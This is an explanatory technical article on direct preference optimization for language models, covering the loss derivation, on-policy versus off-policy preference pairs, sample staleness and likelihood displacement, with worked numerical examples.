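# On-policy and off-policy preference pairs and likelihood displacement in direct preference optimization

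## How direct preference optimization learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response (the chosen one) relative to that of the worse one (the rejected one). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that they considered complex and often unstable. Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF and post-training, Nathan Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models trained with DPO or a close relative, although he thinks most laboratories have the engineering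 resources to reach higher peak performance by other means.

The training loss can improve even as the chosen response becomes less probable, because the loss depends only on how probable that response is relative to the rejected one.

### Probabilities, logarithms and the starting model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole response is a product: the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

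$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

Here, the policy $\pi$ is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning.

Such products are tiny. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.37, the whole response has a probability of around $10^{-43}$. Logarithms make these numbers manageable, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The same response has a log-probability of about −100, or −1 per token. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more likely response. A drop of 1 in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 10 divides it by about 22,000. Long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones because more terms go into the sum.

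Before applying DPO, developers usually train the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect good responses and minimise the negative of their average log-probability, which makes those responses more likely. The SFT loss has no term for responses the model should avoid.

DPO starts from two identical copies of the resulting model. One copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen so that changes in the other can be measured against it. The other is the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. Where Rafailov and colleagues had no access to the SFT model that had produced their preference data, they fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used that instead, so that the reference model would at least give those responses reasonable probability.

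### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation of DPO begins with the goal of RLHF. In that procedure people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which assigns each response a number, to their choices. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

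where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its price.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, explain that the penalty is needed because an optimiser will exploit errors in the reward model, so the policy could drift to responses on which the reward model is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

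This maximisation problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Estimating it for a real language model is very expensive, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can also be solved for the reward:

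$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response is therefore $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how rewards produce choices. It puts the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference of the two rewards enters, and both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy in the place of the unknown optimal one and chose the parameters that make the recorded preferences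 most probable. Each response thereby gets an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since the start of training:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The DPO loss compares the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

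Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities. The two from the reference model never change, so a developer can store them before training starts. The method uses no separate reward model and no sampling inside the training loop. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

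The loss's effect on the policy is easier to see from the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

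The bracket on the right contains two equally weighted terms, one that pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and one that pushes the likelihood of the rejected response down. The weight in front is always between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, when both implicit rewards are zero, approaches 1 if the policy comes to rank the rejected response far above the chosen one, and shrinks towards 0 as the policy ranks the chosen response further above the rejected one. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little to the gradient.

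Rafailov and colleagues considered the weight important because a simpler method without it failed badly. That method, unlikelihood training, raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. On the summarisation task, it produced text that repeated the word "when" over and over, which they attributed to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities.

The bracket combines a push that raises the likelihood of the chosen response when it acts alone with one that lowers the likelihood of the rejected response when it acts alone. Because a training step applies both to the same parameters, neither change is guaranteed, and the push against the rejected response can lower the likelihood of the chosen one too.

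### A loss that depends only on the margin

The margin of a pair is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's. Since the reference model is frozen, its two log-probabilities contribute only a constant, and the loss on one pair reduces to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

with $m_\theta$ the policy's margin and $m_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. Adding the same amount to both of the policy's log-probabilities, or subtracting it from both, leaves the loss exactly where it was.

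If $\beta=0.1$ and both responses in a pair start at a log-probability of −100, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If training then moves the chosen response to −110 and the rejected one to −150, the margin becomes 40, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes 4, and the loss drops to about 0.018. The loss, which training minimises, has fallen even though the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than before. The last row of the table shows a different outcome with the same loss.

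| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Both fall | −110 | −150 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −90 | −130 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The 22,000-fold drop in the response's probability comes from a small change at each token. If the log-probability is spread evenly over 100 tokens, a fall from −100 to −110 lowers each token's probability from 0.37 to 0.33.

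The example also shows the effect of $\beta$. Lambert describes a large $\beta$ as keeping the policy close to the reference model and a small one as letting it deviate. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin must grow by 40 to reach a loss of 0.018, while with $\beta = 0.5$ it must grow by only 8. Neither value determines where the two log-probabilities should lie.

Several groups have observed that the loss does not determine the two responses' probabilities individually. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss supplies only one constraint for two unknown probabilities. In its example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, $\beta$ is 1, and the target is a preference probability of 10/11 rather than certainty. Any policy that makes the chosen response 20 times as likely as the rejected one then fits perfectly.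 Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.002 and 0.0001. Both can shrink towards zero in this ratio without raising the loss, but they can grow only until they sum to one. The ordinary DPO loss, whose target is certainty, has no finite optimum because it keeps falling as the margin grows, and in practice developers stop training early. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the related point that the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen one.

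The log-probabilities of both responses can also rise together. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, tracked log-probabilities on a summarisation dataset and showed one case in which both rose and another in which both fell. The margin widened in each. A joint rise is also a problem if the rejected responses are unsafe and training was meant to make them rarer. It is now standard background that the margin can grow without the chosen response becoming more likely than it was under the reference model. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a study of speech synthesis, notes this in its summary of DPO.

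The derivation of direct preference optimization started from a goal with a single best policy, but the absolute level of the probabilities dropped out when $Z(x)$ cancelled. Preferences fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that exactly one choice of that constant yields a proper probability distribution. But using this to determine the probabilities requires knowing the rewards of all possible responses, and a dataset typically has only two responses per prompt. Tajwar and colleagues remark that the various preference-training methods would in theory find the same optimal policy, given full coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation. Actual training has neither, so what happens to the probability of the chosen response depends on how the optimiser widens the margin.

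### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the fall of the chosen response a name, likelihood displacement, and a formal definition. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ be the parameters before preference training and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ those after it, and suppose that training has succeeded in lowering the loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower than it was:

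$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w\mid x).$$

For a single pair, the condition is $\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w\mid x)<\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w\mid x)$, which the worked example meets, since −110 is less than −100. The definition also covers other losses built on the margin. Over many pairs, the average log-probability of chosen responses can fall even while many of them become more likely, and long responses can dominate the average because their log-probabilities have more terms.

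When the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. The definition does not cover responses that are only slightly worse. For example, suppose the chosen response politely refuses to help with a crime. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to rewordings of that refusal, and catastrophic if it goes to responses that help with the crime, which training was supposed to discourage. The log-probability of the chosen response can fall by the same amount in both cases, so a developer who tracks only that number cannot distinguish them.

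### Three kinds of preference pair

The loss can be computed on any two pieces of text, regardless of their source. An on-policy pair consists of two responses generated by the policy itself or a recent copy of it. An off-policy pair consists of two responses written by other models or people. A mixed pair combines one response from the policy with one from another source. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mixed setting in which a high-quality chosen response stays fixed while the current policy generates new rejected ones.

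Rafailov and colleagues used both on-policy and off-policy pairs in their first experiments. For film reviews, they sampled responses from their own SFT model, which was the policy's starting point. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of responses from a large language model that they could not identify.

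## How pairs sampled from the policy differ from pairs written by others

Developers can get off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in many DPO experiments. Its responses come from a pool of language models, and a strong language model scores them. The original version has four responses per prompt. In each pair, the higher-scoring response is the chosen one. The model later trained on the pairs doesn't write or score the responses, so many developers can reuse the same dataset, but it may contain a lot of text that their own policies would rarely produce.

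The same set of responses can produce pairs with very different gaps in quality. Pan and colleagues added responses from Mistral models to those in UltraFeedback, scored them all with a reward model and sorted the responses to each prompt into five levels of quality. The average score was −0.93 at the top level, −3.22 at the second and −8.54 at the bottom. The average gap was therefore 2.3 when the best response was paired with the second-best and 7.6 when it was paired with the worst.

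Preference pairs can differ in who judged the responses as well as who wrote them, and judges disagree. On a version of UltraFeedback with two responses per prompt, Pan and colleagues found that their reward model and a language model acting as judge ranked the responses differently for 10,000 prompts. A fair comparison between on-policy and off-policy pairs therefore needs the same judge for both. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* by relabelling the UltraFeedback responses with PairRM, the preference model they used as the judge throughout their experiments.

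### Sampling pairs from the policy

To make an on-policy pair, a developer samples several responses to one prompt from the policy, scores them with a reward model, and keeps the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. Both come from the same probability distribution, so they differ only because of chance in the sampling. With more samples, the best and the worst tend to be further apart. Using the worst response may not be essential. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairing the best response with a random one of the rest worked about as well.

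Tajwar and colleagues point out that the new responses in such a pair are scored by a reward model trained on earlier comparisons, not by people, so the reward model's errors pass into the labels.

Pan and colleagues used a different algorithm, which replaces part of an off-policy dataset:

1. Select a fraction of the prompts (10% or 20% in their experiments).
2. For each selected prompt, sample eight responses from the SFT model.
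3. Score the eight with the reward model and keep only the best.
4. Compare its score with that of the dataset's existing chosen response. If the new response scores higher, it becomes the chosen one and the old chosen response becomes the rejected one. Otherwise the old chosen response keeps its place and the new one becomes the rejected response.
5. Combine the new pairs with the untouched ones.

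They call the result on-policy data, but every new pair is mixed, with one response from the policy and one from the dataset. The algorithm also discards the dataset's old rejected response, which can make the two responses in a pair much closer in quality. For example, if the old chosen response scores −1, the old rejected one −8 and the policy's best sample −2, the gap shrinks from 7 to 1.

### How likely the responses are under the policy

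A policy's own samples should be responses to which it gives a fairly high probability. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that off-policy responses, by contrast, probably come from less likely regions of the policy's distribution, on the chosen side as well as the rejected side. They consider this important because pushing down an already unlikely response has side effects on the rest of the distribution. Their argument rests on where the responses come from, and a short calculation shows how far it reaches. If a source $\mu$ writes the responses, their average log-probability under the policy $\pi$ is

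$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=-H(\mu)-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

$H(\mu)$ is the entropy of the source, which is large when its responses vary a lot and zero when it always gives the same response. The KL term is zero for the policy's own samples. For samples from another source, it lowers the average, and the reduction grows as that source differs more from the policy. But another source may also have lower entropy than the policy, which raises the average.

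Off-policy responses are often less likely under the policy than its own samples, but not always. If a prompt has only two possible responses, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy's own samples have an average log-probability of −0.33. A source that writes each response half the time has a lower average, −1.20, as Ren and Sutherland's argument would suggest. But a source that always writes the first response has a higher average, −0.11.

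Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO can narrow the difference. When Ren and Sutherland did this with a preference dataset, the average log-probability of the chosen responses rose from about −130 to −90, which is an increase in probability by a factor of more than $10^{17}$. The log-probability of the rejected responses, which were not used in this training, rose slightly and then declined. When DPO begins, the chosen responses in an off-policy dataset may therefore be fairly likely under the policy while the rejected responses are still unlikely.

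Sampling settings also affect how closely pairs match the policy. Pan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, dividing the model's token scores by 0.6 before applying softmax. This favours tokens that were already likely. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the sampler picks the first with a probability of 0.91. Even new samples therefore follow a sharpened version of the policy, and on average they are likelier under the policy than samples drawn at a temperature of 1.

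### Likeness and style

Responses from two different sources probably differ more than two samples from one model. Tajwar and colleagues believed this was true of UltraFeedback, where a GPT-4 response may be paired with one from the weaker GPT-3.5. They gave this as the reason chosen responses gained probability in their UltraFeedback run but lost it in their run on another dataset, AlpacaFarm. The policies also differed in size, with 7 billion parameters versus 1.4 billion, so the two runs do not isolate the effect of having more distinct pairs.

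Responses with different meanings can still have similar effects on training. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small models on one type of response at a time and recorded how the log-probabilities of other types changed. The types included ChatGPT's rewordings of both chosen and rejected responses. By this measure, all the ChatGPT-written responses were very similar, regardless of meaning. Ren and Sutherland guess that a language model has preferred idioms and phrases, which act as a kind of fingerprint. The finding may not hold in general, because it concerns only ChatGPT's writing and the largest model they tested had 2.8 billion parameters.

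The two responses in an off-policy pair can therefore still be similar. Two ChatGPT responses can give contradictory answers and still affect the policy's parameters in much the same way. This may even be true in the example of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, since OpenAI has used both models in ChatGPT. Both responses in an on-policy pair come from the same model, so they are probably similar in this way too.

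Style raises a separate problem when the two responses in a pair come from different sources. If one source wins most of the comparisons, its style predicts the label. The policy can then lower the DPO loss by making that style more likely and the other less likely, without improving the content. The problem is worst when an outside source always supplies the chosen response and the policy always supplies the rejected one. The algorithm of Pan and colleagues weakens the link between style and label because the policy's response sometimes wins. When the policy writes both responses, authorship can't predict the label, although features such as length can still correlate with a high score.

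Response lengths in experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that training on pairs written by others shifts a policy toward the style of those pairs. One round of DPO on UltraFeedback pairs more than doubled the average response length of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, while one round on its own samples increased it by about half. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote much longer responses before this training. UltraFeedback pairs shortened them by about a sixth, and its own samples lengthened them slightly. The UltraFeedback pairs therefore brought two very different models to roughly similar response lengths. The response lengths of Phi-2, a third and smaller model, changed little with either kind of pair.

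### How samples go stale

Being on-policy is a matter of degree. A response is fully on-policy only for the first update after the policy generates it. That update changes the policy, and later updates usually move it further from the version that generated the response. The KL divergence between the current policy and the sampling policy measures how far off-policy the samples have become.

Tajwar and colleagues varied staleness deliberately. Their training proceeds in rounds. Each round draws $B$ samples, splits them into minibatches of $M$ and makes one update per minibatch. With $T$ passes over the samples, the policy goes through

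$$T\times\frac{B}{M}$$

updates before new samples arrive. One way to make the data staler is to draw more samples per round. In one experiment $M$ was 64 and $B$ ranged from 64 to 256, with a single pass. At $B=64$ every update used fresh samples, and at $B=256$ the fourth update of each round used samples that were three updates old. The other way is to raise $T$, so that each sample contributes to several gradient steps.

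They tested these two controls on reinforcement learning algorithms and on supervised training with high-scoring samples, but not on DPO. In a toy problem with a known reward, the policy learned faster from the same total number of samples when they were drawn in smaller, more frequent batches. Staleness hurt performance most when the reference model rarely produced the best responses. It hardly mattered in a language task that rewarded responses of average length, because the policy needed to change very little.

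Reusing samples did less damage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, performed about as well with eight passes as with one. Supervised training on the best of several samples improved when $T$ went from one to two, but got worse with much more reuse. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of reuse to a correction that removes the influence of samples whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. The DPO loss has no such correction and does not depend on which version of the policy wrote the responses, so PPO's result may not carry over to DPO.

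DPO runs commonly make far more updates between rounds of sampling than these experiments did. Pan and colleagues sampled once, from the SFT model, and then trained for two passes over 41,633 prompts in batches of 32. That makes about 2,600 updates, all on samples from the starting policy. Their learning rate was low, so the number of updates does not show how far the policy moved, but data that starts on-policy can be distinctly off-policy by the end of such a run.

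### One-off, iterative and online generation

How stale the samples become depends mostly on how often the developer draws new ones. Generating them all once, before DPO starts, takes the least work. Pan and colleagues replaced 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs this way, which required sampling and scoring about 67,000 responses, eight for each of about 8,300 prompts. Once the responses are scored, the developer no longer needs the reward model, and training runs as it would on any fixed dataset.

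In each round of iterative DPO, the developer samples responses from the latest policy, scores them, forms pairs and trains on those pairs. The next round starts from the resulting model. If each round uses a new share of the prompts, the total number of samples need not be higher than with one-off generation. However, the developer has to keep switching between generation and training and have a judge available every round, which is slow if the judge is a person.

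Tajwar and colleagues recommend sampling from the current policy in each round rather than from the reference model, which may not cover the best responses. The developer must also decide whether to keep the reference model fixed or update it to the latest policy. If it is updated, every implicit reward resets to zero. Sun and colleagues note that some groups use on-policy pairs from the start, while others train on off-policy pairs first. They tested all four orders of on-policy and off-policy data over two rounds.

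Fully online DPO draws new responses for every update or every few updates. The policy changes little between generating a response and training on it, but it has to keep generating text and the judge has to keep scoring it. Pan and colleagues warn that using a judge this often can considerably increase computation and annotation costs. The reference model must also remain in memory, because its log-probabilities cannot be computed before the responses exist.

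On-policy DPO does more work per update than offline DPO, but it can still finish sooner. In a synthetic task that rewarded short responses, Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours on a single GPU to reach the result that offline DPO reached in 1.3 hours. PPO, which also samples as it trains, took 4.8 hours. However, this task favours on-policy sampling because samples become faster to generate as the policy learns to write shorter responses. With long responses or a human judge, generation and scoring could easily take more time than the faster learning saves.

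## Why the chosen response can lose probability

The DPO gradient has two terms, one to raise the log-likelihood of the chosen response and one to lower that of the rejected response. Because both terms update the same parameters, each also affects the other response, a dependence that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Introductions to DPO often describe the terms as if each affected only its own response. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a DPO update as increasing the log-likelihood of the chosen response and decreasing that of the rejected one. A short calculation shows when entanglement makes the chosen response less likely.

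### One training step on one pair

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_l$ the gradient of the rejected response's. These are the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each log-probability fastest. A DPO step of size $\eta$ on a single pair moves the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,c,$$

where $c$ is the weight from the DPO gradient. If the step is small, the change in a response's log-probability is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$. An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. It is large and positive when two long vectors point in similar directions, and the inner product of a vector with itself is its squared norm (its squared length). The two changes are therefore

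$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

Suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the two gradients is 5. In units of $C$, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 4 from the upward push on that response and falls by 5 from the downward push on the rejected one, a net change of −1. The rejected response's log-probability rises by 5 from the first push and falls by 9 from the second, a net change of −4. The margin grows by 3, so the loss decreases.

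The margin can't shrink in a small enough step, because subtracting the second formula from the first gives $C\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. This rules out a fall in the chosen response combined with a rise in the rejected one. Three outcomes remain, apart from ties:

| Outcome | Size of the inner product | Squared norms (chosen, rejected) and inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
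|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | Below both squared norms | 4, 9 and 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| Both fall | Above the chosen response's squared norm, below the rejected one's | 4, 9 and 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Both rise | Above the rejected response's squared norm, below the chosen one's | 9, 4 and 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The condition for the chosen response to rise is easier to interpret if both sides are divided by the two norms:

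$$\frac{\langle g_w,g_l\rangle}{\lVert g_w\rVert\,\lVert g_l\rVert}\;<\;\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert}{\lVert g_l\rVert}.$$

The left side is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which measures how well their directions agree and is at most 1. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, the right side is above 1, so the chosen response's probability must rise. A small step on one pair therefore lowers that probability only if the rejected response has the longer gradient and the two gradients point in similar enough directions. In the example, the cosine similarity is 5/6, which is greater than the ratio of the norms, 2/3, so the chosen response's probability falls.

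$\beta$, the learning rate and the weight $c$ all enter through $C$, so they affect the size of both changes but not their signs. As the policy's margin grows past the reference model's, $c$ shrinks and the chosen response's probability falls more slowly, but nothing in the loss brings it back up.

### Why the rejected gradient is often the longer one

Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response often had the larger gradient norm in their experiments. They do not give a general explanation, but the softmax function may partly explain it. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's scores has the entry $1-p$ for that token, where $p$ is its probability, and minus the token's probability for every other token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the gradient is $(0.1,-0.1)$ for a token with a probability of 0.9 and $(0.9,-0.9)$ for a token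 with a probability of 0.1, which gives squared norms of 0.02 and 1.62. Unlikely text therefore tends to have a larger gradient with respect to the scores, although the gradient with respect to the model's parameters also depends on the rest of the network.

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes them more likely before DPO begins, which should make their gradients smaller relative to those of the rejected responses. DPO then usually makes the rejected responses less likely, so their gradients may grow even larger during training. The number of tokens in a response also affects the size of its gradient, which is the sum of the gradients of its tokens.

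### What happened in the summarisation runs

Yuan and colleagues tested DPO and several related losses on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one pass over the data with $\beta=0.1$. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall together, with the rejected one falling further. They measured these log-probabilities on an evaluation set, so the fall extended beyond the training pairs.

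Yuan and colleagues used models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, but did not fine-tune them on the chosen summaries before DPO. The probability of the chosen summaries still fell, so such fine-tuning cannot explain the drop. The pairs were also off-policy, because the dataset dates from 2020 and both models are newer. This shows that displacement does not require on-policy sampling.

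The opposite failure is for both responses to become more likely. Yuan and colleagues observed this in one run, most clearly towards the end of training. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −100, and training raises the chosen one to −60 and the rejected one to −90. With $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049, even though the rejected response has become about 22,000 times as likely.

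Under the conditions in the table, both responses can gain probability only if the chosen response has the larger gradient, which is plausible when that response is long or very unlikely under the policy. A mixed pair could easily fit that description if a stronger model wrote the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one. Some losses designed to break the coupling put more weight on the chosen response, which makes it easier for the chosen response's probability to rise but harder for the rejected response's probability to fall.

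### Tokens that the two responses share

The gradient of a whole response can hide very different effects at individual tokens. To separate them, Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses that are identical except for one token in the middle. Before that token the responses have the same text and the same probabilities, so the two pushes cancel and nothing changes. At the differing token the chosen response gains. If the policy gives the chosen token a probability of $p_w$ and the rejected token $p_l$, the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to

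$$1-p_w+p_l,$$

which is never negative. With $p_w=0.7$ and $p_l=0.2$, the gain is 0.5.

The chosen response can lose probability after the differing token, where both responses continue with the same words. DPO pushes the probability of each shared word up in the context of the chosen response and down in the context of the rejected one. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the policy gives the shared word a probability of 0.6 in the chosen response and 0.3 in the rejected one. The gradients of the word's log-probability with respect to the scores are then $(0.4,-0.4)$ and $(0.7,-0.7)$. Their squared norms are 0.32 and 0.98 and their inner product is 0.56, so the word's log-probability changes by $0.32-0.56=-0.24$ in the chosen response and $0.56-0.98=-0.42$ in the rejected one. Three such words would lower the chosen response's log-probability by 0.72, more than the 0.5 it gained at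 the differing token.

Yuan and colleagues proved that the later words lose probability under two simplifying assumptions. First, the policy gives the shared words a higher probability after the chosen token than after the rejected one, and gives every alternative word a lower probability. Second, a change to the scores at a given position carries over fully from one response to the other. In a real network, the change carries over only partially because the text before the shared words differs, so the direction of the effect should be more reliable than its size.

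The analysis was tested on GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model. Each prompt was a short message, such as a remark about a coming birthday, and the response had to classify its sentiment. The chosen response gave the correct label, and the rejected response gave the opposite one. In the shortest format, the response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". Longer formats added "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement" after the label.

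After fine-tuning and then DPO, the chosen response gained probability only in the single-word format. It lost some with the short ending and more with the long one. The cosine similarity of the gradients also behaved as expected. It quickly dropped below zero in the single-word format, but was positive with the added endings and higher for the longer one. Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradients token by token in a fourth format, which put shared words before the label as well. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some identical words were almost parallel.

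One result doesn't fit. With both endings, the chosen response fell even though the measured gradients met the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation for small steps may be too loose. The condition also covers only one pair, while training normally averages the gradients of many. In a batch of pairs indexed by $i$, the change in one chosen response is approximately

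$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx\sum_i C_i\,\big\langle g_w,\;g_{w,i}-g_{l,i}\big\rangle,$$

with the constant factor for averaging included in $C_i$. Every pair contributes, including pairs with other prompts. In the sentiment data this could matter a great deal, because "Positive" is the chosen label for cheerful messages and the rejected label for gloomy ones. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that longer shared endings cause larger falls, but it does not show that the condition for a single pair can predict which responses will fall.

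### The limit set by probabilities that add up to one

Gradient entanglement depends on the network. A second constraint holds for any model that assigns probabilities to responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, considered how far the policy's log-probabilities can rise, on average, for responses sampled from the reference model. For whole responses, the relation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0.$$

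The average on the left is the expected change in log-probability since the start of DPO. Because a KL divergence is never negative, this average is never positive, and it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. This divergence averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92, for an average of −0.22. Losing 0.3 in probability lowers the logarithm more than gaining 0.3 raises it, so any change from equal probabilities makes the average negative.

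The same constraint applies to preference pairs if both responses are independent samples from the reference model. Labelling one of them as chosen doesn't alter the sum of the two changes. With $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities since the start of training,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_w]+\mathbb{E}[\Delta_l]=-2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

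The chosen responses can therefore rise on average only if the rejected ones fall by at least as much. This constraint allows displacement but doesn't make it inevitable. If the divergence is 5 and the rejected responses fall by 30 on average, the chosen responses rise by 20. If the rejected responses fall by only 4, the chosen ones must fall by 6.

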